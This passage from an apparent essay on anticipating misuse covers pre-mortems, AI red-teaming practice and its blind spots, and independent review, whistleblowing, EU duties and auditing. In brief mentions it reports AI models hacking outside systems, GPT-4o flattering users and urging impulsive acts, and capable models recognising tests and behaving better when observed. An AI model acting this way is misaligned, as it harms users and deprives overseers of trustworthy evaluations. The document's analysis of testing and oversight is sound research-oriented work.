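*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) examined what people did after a pre-mortem. Across three studies and a pilot, 2,345 participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals, or solved anagrams. A pre-mortem reduced their overconfidence, but they were no more likely to act to improve their results, such as by doing research or updating a prediction. They also blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, like bad luck.

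That side effect is a particular danger with misuse, because a team could list many malicious users and conclude that the world is full of bad people. Asking why nobody stopped the abuse should partly counteract this, though no one seems to have tested it. The participants were also individuals working on their own predictions and goals, so a product team with a manager and a deadline might behave differently.

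Evidence that pre-mortems help teams is mixed. Army cadets who used one to plan short field exercises committed fewer fouls than when they used the standard military method. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed 68 people in ten teams through a year-long project. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons their game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent this. Many of the reasons were that the game was too complicated, for example with too many levels. Yet few teams made their game simpler. They had imagined the problem, told everyone who mattered and written down a solution, but cutting levels would have meant giving up something they wanted to build.

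A company would face the same difficulty with a feature that is both popular and easy to abuse. None of these pre-mortem experiments involved misuse, so the case for using a pre-mortem against it rests on the torpedo study, common sense and the little effort it takes. A company can collect better evidence by keeping its list of imagined misuses and comparing it, a year after launch, with the complaints it has received. The next pre-mortem should probably include a teenager if customers have been using the voice app to clone their teachers' voices and call in sick.

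## Red teaming: what it finds and what it misses

After a pre-mortem, the makers of the voice app know that somebody might copy a stranger's voice, but not whether the live sentence would prevent this. Red teaming is meant to find out by having somebody play the misuser and try.

### From war games to chatbots

Armies used red teaming long before software companies did. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice to the war games of the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. After intelligence failures in Iraq, the US Army set up a school at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, that turned red teaming into a general method for questioning a plan's assumptions.

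Computer security specialists adopted the term "red teaming" for exercises that start from a particular attacker and look for weaknesses he could use. AI companies then borrowed the term, and its meaning became looser. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six exercises, mostly by AI companies, and 104 research papers. The label covered crowdworkers who spent about half an hour trying to provoke a model, experts who worked for months, and software that attacked other software. Some exercises had a narrow target, such as risks to national security, while others looked for anything "harmful". Only three of the six led to published examples of what testers found. A company's statement that it has red-teamed a product therefore means little unless the company also says who tested it, for how long, and what they were looking for.

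### How to run a misuse exercise

The exercise starts with a threat model, which sets out who might harm whom, and how. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, suggest asking "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For the voice app, the two hostile personas, the fraudster and the husband, would each need their own threat model and test.

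The company then recruits testers who know the threat. OpenAI has used outside specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, medicine and regional politics. The makers of the voice app would probably learn more from a fraud investigator than from a second audio engineer.

Testers also need a version of the product to work on, and each has a drawback. Testing an early version without safeguards shows the worst the product can do, but the results may be out of date by launch. Testing the finished version shows whether the safeguards work, but leaves less time for repairs. The most realistic tests use the product after release, when people may already have been harmed.

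What a red team finds also depends on how much time it has. In the exercises Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two companies tested their models for six or seven months before release. Some crowdworkers kept returning to the kind of harm that was easiest to produce and did not try the harder ones.

OpenAI asks its testers to record what they typed, what the model did, what kind of harm resulted and how serious they thought it was. Staff then decide whether the result breaks an existing rule or calls for a new one. Each serious finding also needs someone responsible for responding to it. Feffer and colleagues' questions for planners include how much risk is acceptable, who is in charge of the fix, and how anyone will know whether it worked. These questions, like the conditions for delaying a launch, are best settled before testing starts.

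After a fix, the testers should repeat the attempt that succeeded and then try variations on it, because a real misuser will reword a request that fails. Someone should also check that authors can still copy their own voices. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI turns testers' attempts into automated tests that it can run on later models. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI had a language model write many more requests based on the testers' own.

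### Testers look for what the brief tells them to

A red team's instructions can exclude a type of misuse before testing starts. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or related work. One, an outside expert who helped test a government chatbot, was given a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and had to see whether the chatbot would produce any of them. Such a test is unlikely to reveal that a chatbot can help with fraud, since a letter that tricks a pensioner need not contain any of the listed terms.

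In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (November 2026), Feffer, Qian and colleagues measured how much the instructions matter. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods, then rewrote five real sets of instructions to name different harms in more or less detail. They gave the resulting 45 versions to an AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five AI models. Another model judged which attacks succeeded.

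Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for changing the model under attack. So when an exercise finds little harm, the instructions may be the reason almost as easily as the model. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions gave examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they left it undefined (18.7%).

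The last two comparisons are the weakest, because the original instructions differed in more than their examples and definitions. The attackers were also AI models, and people may be better at ignoring a bad brief. One result still seems directly useful to companies. On the best-guarded model reported to show this pattern, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the brief asked for physical harm in general, but 5.3% when it named a specific danger, such as making a particular poison. A company that tested only the specific danger would have thought its model safer than it was, although some of the harm from the broad brief may have been milder.

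Testers also need to agree on what counts as harm. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found that 23 of 76 red-teaming papers did not define it and five developed their own definitions. They applied eight automated scoring methods to identical responses from two older AI models. For one model's 520 responses, the share counted as successful attacks ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator put it at 5.0%. One method counted every answer without a refusal, and another flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Two methods gave opposite results for which model was safer, though under one of them the difference between the models could have been chance.

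Human judges only partly solve the problem. One of the researchers did the annotation in that study and found that people may accept an invented claim about a country they don't know. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that people's harm ratings of the same dangerous content shifted by 100 points when the wording changed.

### Testers who resemble the developers

In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue that internal teams have a "familiarity blind spot". Most internal testers are adults with technical jobs, so they test for the failures that such people can imagine. A message that a security researcher recognises at once as manipulation may seem like friendly conversation to a child and make no sense to an older person with failing memory. Williams and Scurrell want teams to include child psychologists and specialists in ageing.

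Interviews support the claim that teams are narrow. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 people, none of whom had worked with anyone outside computer science specifically on red teaming language models. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said that testers who know how a model was trained look for faults in the same places and become less creative. Background also affects how testers judge what they find. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did.

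None of this shows that a more varied team finds more of the misuse that later happens. To test that, a company would have to give different teams the same product and compare their findings with a year of complaints. In the meantime, it can do what one firm in the Chinese interviews did and recruit aggressive customers to join its professional testers.

Outsiders do find things that insiders miss. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR found several weaknesses nobody had known about. METR's staff are AI researchers too, so their advantage probably came from a fresh view and unusually good access to Anthropic's systems, staff and documents, rather than a different background.

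Government testers have also benefited from access that criminals don't have, though criminals can take as much time as they like. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company let the testers see the scores its filters gave each attempt so they could refine their attacks. OpenAI gave British testers versions of its models without any safeguards, according to CyberScoop.

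### Before the customers arrive

Red teaming usually comes late. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said it began after the software was built, and four said it sometimes began just before release. By then, fixing a serious problem requires expensive rework. Testers also can't yet observe real customers, and few had used any research on them. When asked whom they were trying to protect, the testers gave vague answers.

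Some harm also takes months to develop. Williams and Scurrell point out that a short test before launch can't reveal a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot. OpenAI similarly found that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

The statistics in their paper are less convincing. Williams and Scurrell cite Stanford University's AI Index for a rise in reported AI incidents from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 (up 56.4%) and 362 in 2025 (up about 55%). They take the rise as a sign that safety work is falling behind. But the number of people using AI also grew quickly, and journalists have become more interested in its failures. A count of incidents can't separate these causes or show how many a red team had missed.

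They also cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers had exploited 42% of certain software flaws before anyone disclosed them publicly, and they call this invisible to testing before release. The opposite seems closer to the truth, because a flaw that attackers find first was often in the software when it went on sale, so a better test might have caught it. They add that 9% of AI tools registered with the US medical regulator have a plan for monitoring after release. That is worrying for patients, but it is weak evidence about chatbots.

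Their main argument rests on who does the testing and when, so it holds without these numbers. They go too far in calling self-evaluation "structurally incapable" of ensuring safety, unless they mean that no test can ensure it. Both belonged to OpenAI's network of outside testers, so they know the work well, and may also think highly of outside testers.

### Automated attackers

Software can make more attempts in an hour than a person can in a month. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people to solve 30 security puzzles involving AI models. People who used automation solved 69.5% of the puzzles they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. On puzzles that needed a creative idea, people who succeeded by hand were often faster.

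The comparison probably overstates the advantage of automation. Participants chose their own methods, and those who could write a program to attack a puzzle were likely more skilled and determined than those who typed a few guesses. Dreadnode, the company behind the study, also works in this field. Still, skill alone probably doesn't explain a difference of 22 percentage points.

Automated testers can also be reliable without being thorough. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), AI models repeatedly attacked the same deliberately vulnerable system. One model fully succeeded in 85% of its runs. Another did so in 56%, but took 98 different routes in 100 runs. The first model would be better for checking whether a fix worked, and the second for finding vulnerabilities.

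Hostile personas may help automated attackers as well as designers. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) describes an automated attacker that writes its requests in the character of a security expert or an ordinary user. Its requests stayed varied, and its success rate was, at best, 144.1% higher than that of an earlier method.

The best evidence from outside the laboratory concerns software flaws. In 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American technology companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding them. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares these companies with Chinese and Russian ones that had no access. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Outside researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, reported about half as many in these companies'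 code and more in other companies' code. Mosk found no sign that attackers exploited the extra flaws.

Red teaming for misuse will be harder to automate than security testing, because a program can usually tell whether it has broken into a computer but can't easily tell whether a recording would humiliate someone's ex-wife. Wan and colleagues also found that scoring methods disagree with each other, a problem that will affect a million automated attempts as much as a hundred manual ones.

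### What a clean result proves

If testers try 1,000 times to copy a voice without permission and fail every time, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3% (3 divided by 1,000), by the approximation used earlier for quiet product launches. At that rate, a misuser who made 500 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. On Dreadnode's puzzles, fewer than 2% of individual attempts succeeded, but people eventually solved 49% of the puzzles they tried.

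Even the 0.3% holds only if misusers try the same sorts of things as the testers. A capable AI model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) concludes that, for such models, observing no failures is no longer strong evidence of safety.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the goal of AI red teaming as coverage, meaning a view of all the ways a system could do harm. Nobody can list all of these, but a company can estimate how many its testers have missed by using two teams that don't talk to each other. If one finds 12 weaknesses and the other finds 10, with 4 on both lists, then the second team found a third of what the first team found. If it also found a third of all the weaknesses, there are about 30 in total. Together the teams found 18, so about 12 remain undiscovered.

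This method, which biologists use to count fish, works only if the teams search independently and all the weaknesses are about equally easy to find. Two teams of young engineers with the same brief will find many of the same weaknesses, so the company will underestimate how many remain. Hiring a different kind of second team therefore helps the company find more weaknesses and estimate the remainder more accurately.

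### Is red teaming for show?

Feffer and colleagues warned in 2024 that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk came close to "security theater". Testers found problems in all of the paper's six cases, and no company decided against releasing its model. A company that fixes a problem may have no reason to cancel a release, but the companies often said so little about their fixes that outsiders couldn't judge whether they were good enough.

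Since then, more cases have become public in which testing changed a product. OpenAI has described how testers found prompts that got sexual images past DALL-E's safeguards, and how it strengthened those safeguards before release. Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new flaws in ChatGPT agent that could, in some conditions, let an attacker control a user's session or impersonate the user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The firm also reports that Anthropic changed the design of its filters after American and British testers got round them.

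Meta's red team reported in June 2025 that an unreleased chatbot had failed 66.8% of tests on child sexual exploitation and 54.8% of tests on suicide and self-harm. Meta said it halted the release after the tests. An expert witness cited the results in New Mexico's child safety case, according to *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (Axios, 2026).

OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 even though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. It went ahead because the automated tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version. Three days later the company began to withdraw the update, because it flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the launch as "the wrong call". This was not strictly red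 teaming, because the testers were not playing adversaries, but the company had to weigh the same kind of evidence.

Meta's record is also mixed. According to LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, a court filing alleges that Mark Zuckerberg approved giving minors access to AI companions after safety staff warned that the companions could have sexual conversations. In one of the Chinese interviews, a tester said his team had paused the sensors of a weather prediction system. The weakness was in the system's basic design, and the defenders could not fix it. The managers were furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks.

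These cases suggest that companies act on findings when the fix is quick or the test results are very bad. OpenAI could repair ChatGPT agent in a day, and few executives would want to defend a chatbot that failed two thirds of its child safety tests. The GPT-4o testers had only a vague feeling that something was wrong, and the data were favourable. OpenAI has since promised to block launches on the basis of such judgements even when the data look good, which would be a real change if it keeps the promise.

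The known cases are not a representative sample, however, so nobody can say what share of red teaming is for show. A product that a company quietly cancels usually stays secret, and the public learned of Meta's test results only because the state's expert used them against the company.

It is easier to judge a single exercise, by asking beforehand which result would delay the launch and who would decide. One of the testers Ren and colleagues interviewed found this out on the fifth day, when his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win because it would save a lot of trouble later.

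## Independent review, outside reporting and legal duties to look

Red teamers whose boss can order them to lose an exercise need someone else to report to. Companies and governments have tried several ways to arrange this. Most come from aviation, nuclear power and finance, so the evidence is mostly about accidents and fraud rather than misuse.

### Safety staff who can delay a launch

If the people who study misuse work for the manager launching the product, their findings may go no further than that manager. Barkett and colleagues recommend a separate safety organisation that can delay or stop a release and that managers under pressure to ship cannot overrule. This would help with reporting misuse and acting on it, but not with misuse that the safety staff haven't imagined.

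The US Navy has had a similar arrangement since the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Engineers outside the submarine programme decide which designs are safe enough, and the programme manager can choose only among those. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which lacked full safety certification. This is an impressive record, though submarines also improved in other ways.

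After the Challenger disaster, NASA set up a safety office that reported to the head of the agency. But when the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts, investigators found that safety staff still relied on funding from the programmes they were checking. A company can also weaken an independent team by making it rely on product teams for funding, or by telling it about a product only two weeks before launch.

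Since 2024, OpenAI's board has had a safety committee that can delay releases. But the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The hacking was misalignment rather than misuse, but a warning about stalkers could fail in the same way if executives dismissed it before it reached the committee.

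Giving the job to somebody senior can create a conflict of interest. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, is also one of its founders, so he has the standing to contradict the chief executive but presumably also a large financial stake in the next launch. Letting safety staff delay a launch for two weeks while the directors decide might be a reasonable compromise, since it would make the staff hard to ignore without giving them the final decision.

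### Written replies to objections

Barkett and colleagues also want companies to record safety objections, answer them in writing, and pass them up a separate chain of command. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a procedure like this for its own employees, who can file a formal opinion when they disagree with a decision. A small panel, including a member chosen from the employee's suggestions, reviews the opinion, and a senior manager replies in writing. A similar rule might have helped the evening before the Challenger launch, when NASA officials at other sites did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected.

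No one seems to have tested whether written replies to objections change decisions. They are easy to game, because a manager can answer every objection with "risk accepted". A reply is more useful if the manager has to name a test result that would change his mind. Written replies also create records that company lawyers fear, so a manager may encourage staff to raise objections in person instead.

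### Whistleblowers

When managers suppress a finding, an employee can report it outside the organisation. In a 2010 paper, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors or the securities regulator did. But 82% of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities. In health care, where a whistleblower can collect a share of whatever the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Money evidently encourages reporting, but such rewards are harder to offer for misuse such as stalking, where there may be little money to recover.

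California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. Those employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a superior. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the employee every month on the investigation. An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

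The protection covers only employees whose work is assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on the product team may not qualify. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed eight people, would fall far below that threshold, as would most stalking and fraud. Other California law protects employees who report illegal acts, whatever their job. An employee who knows of serious misuse is therefore least protected when the misuse is neither catastrophic nor the result of anything illegal by the company.

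Whistleblowing can make a company more secretive. After Frances Haugen's leak in 2021, Facebook restricted access to some of its internal discussion groups on safety. This makes another leak less likely, but it also keeps warnings from colleagues who could have used them. Leaks also cannot provide findings from studies that the company decided not to do.

### Reporting without blame

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after its pilots misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly survived the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

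The US Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to share reports of near misses. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which cannot punish them, instead of to the aviation regulator. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection doesn't extend to accidents or crimes. Barkett and colleagues want an anonymous version for AI. The aviation system is confidential rather than anonymous, which is better for investigation because NASA's analysts can telephone the person who wrote the report before they remove the name.

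The system has collected about two million reports, and flying has become much safer, though much of the improvement came from new technology and training. Reporting a danger does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. In November 2018, between the first Boeing 737 MAX crash and the second in March 2019, a US captain used the system to call the plane's flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient".

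A similar system for misuse would mainly help companies learn from one another. If fraudsters were posing as survey-takers to get victims to read out the voice app's live sentence, its makers could warn all other voice-cloning companies. But pilots have a strong personal reason to report dangers because they are on the plane, whereas misuse mostly hurts strangers. A published report could also teach criminals the trick, so some reports should go only to companies that can fix the problem. A company might also report a danger it had knowingly accepted just to gain immunity, so the protection should cover honest mistakes but not decisions to do nothing.

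Governments have so far preferred to require reports of serious incidents. Under SB 53, frontier developers have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to tell an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These deadlines are useful after a disaster, but they don't apply to near misses like United's.

### European duties to look

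All the practices described so far depend on somebody having looked for misuse. European law requires some companies to assess misuse whether or not they suspect any.

| Rule | Who has to look | What they have to consider | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 37 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Illegal content and harm to rights, elections, public security, health and children, including through fake accounts and automated abuse | Yearly audit, at the platform's expense |
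| AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Risks to health, safety and rights from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse | For most uses, none before sale |
| Code of practice for general-purpose AI, safety chapter | Companies that sign it and make the most capable models | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and other large-scale risks they identify | EU's AI Office, and usually outside evaluators |

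Article 34 of the Digital Services Act has applied to the first large platforms since 2023. It requires them to assess their risks every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Under Article 37, auditors then check their compliance, and a platform that rejects an auditor's recommendation has to explain why. The Act also requires each platform to have a compliance officer who reports directly to top management, although that officer cannot stop a launch.

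The first audit reports came out in late 2024. Many platforms received a negative overall opinion, but one negative conclusion about any duty is enough for that. Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, so readers learned least about the areas of greatest concern. The auditors also had no agreed standard for a good risk assessment, and often checked whether a platform had followed a process rather than whether it had found the main dangers. Civil society groups complained that the first risk assessments concentrated on what users post and gave little evidence that the safeguards worked.

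The Commission can check more than a company's paperwork. In July 2025 it provisionally found that the online marketplace Temu had based its risk assessment on general information about the industry instead of details of its own site. Officials had test-shopped there and concluded that customers were very likely to come across illegal products, including baby toys. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating Grok, partly to establish whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's features to its site. If X had not, the duty had failed to prompt an assessment, but officials could still enforce it without tracing each victim.

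Article 9 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to analyse misuse. Providers of high-risk systems must evaluate reasonably foreseeable misuse, take measures against it, and update both using what they learn after the sale. The duty has no track record yet, because the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys. Most chatbots and image generators are not high-risk systems, so Article 9 would not have covered Grok's edits of photographs. A company can also try to avoid the duty by describing its product's purpose more narrowly.

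Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which the Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with them. Signatories report to the AI Office on each of their most capable models. They also normally bring in outside evaluators, unless the model resembles one they have already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. The four risks that every signatory must assess are close to those in the companies' own frameworks, so fraud, harassment and sexual images are again assessed only if somebody decides to add them.

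### The White House accord

The United States has relied on a promise that the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia made on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

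The companies set dates in December. By 31 December 2026 each has to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for the controls, though the auditor need not have started work by then. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. The pledges are still voluntary and include no date for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

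The accord addresses the problem of competition, since all six companies agreed to bear similar costs at the same time. But a company that spends less on the work than its rivals risks only embarrassment. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

Misuse is also a small part of the accord. The accord mentions cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, but the controls due to be announced in December are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is mainly a misalignment problem. An auditor could check everything the accord requires without examining whether stalkers use the models.

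### What METR found at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR, the non-profit that had earlier found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, provided a good example of what outsiders can learn from access. The case concerns how fast AI is accelerating AI research, but the same reporting problem arises with misuse.

In a public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less confident, putting the central estimate just below two and adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was consistent with 1.97, but it left out how close the estimate was to two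 and how unsure the company was about it.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had also objected to Anthropic's February report, partly because the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. Repeated reviews by the same outsiders make it harder for a company to leave an objection unanswered.

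METR's review of Anthropic took a lot of access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They saw internal data but did not try the unreleased models themselves, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

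Anthropic also controlled what the public saw. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the details could help other developers go faster, is plausible, but readers have to take METR's word for much of the argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company. A subpoena could let officials check the evidence without giving it to competitors, provided they kept it secret.

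The terms may be improving. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of a lighter review, released in October, of another part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed this in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and said the company had made no redactions.

The August report did contain one important disclosure about misuse. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological weapons. Finding a gap that nobody at the company has noticed takes somebody who submits requests the filter should block, because documents and staff interviews are unlikely to reveal it.

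### Who pays the auditor

METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used the company's models for free. Platforms pay most auditors under the Digital Services Act, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. An experiment there found that auditors reported 7% of plants as breaking the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Even if all the reported plants really broke the limit, so did 52 of every 93 plants that passed. A pass was therefore almost worthless, since at best it lowered the chance that a plant was breaking the limit from 59% to 56%.

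In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues changed the auditing rules for a random group of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others recheck some of their readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. The auditors became 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution.

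This is stronger evidence than any available on AI audits, and it supports the recommendation by Barkett and colleagues that AI companies should not fund their own evaluators. But pollution is easier to recheck than misuse, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney. Two honest auditors may disagree about whether a company should have anticipated a particular fraud. The pool of qualified AI evaluators is also small, and many of them may hope to work for the companies one day.

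### Paperwork and small companies

Companies can treat compulsory assessments as mere paperwork. Paying a lawyer to describe an industry's general risks costs much less than surveying users, and a company that finds no problems doesn't have to fix any. Regulators can make this harder by asking for facts that a company can't copy from a template, such as how many victims complained last year, which tests failed, and what the company changed as a result.

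The cost also falls more heavily on small companies. A $1 million audit takes 0.1% of revenue at a company with sales of $1 billion, but 20% at one with sales of $5 million. Williams and Scurrell cite a survey in which fewer than half of organisations monitored the AI systems they had in use for problems including misuse, and only 9% of small firms did. Secret rules can also favour large companies. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that smaller AI developers were unhappy about a federal rulebook that the White House had kept private, although officials had gone over an evaluation framework with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic.

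Lawmakers usually limit these duties with size thresholds. The Digital Services Act requires audits only of the largest platforms, and SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This spares small companies a ruinous expense, but it also exempts those with the least to lose in a lawsuit, including firms like the one that sold the AirTag Silencer. Such a company could write a one-page list of likely misuses, with a named person responsible for each, in perhaps a day. A regulator could check a random sample of these lists, as the researchers in Gujarat did with the pollution readings.
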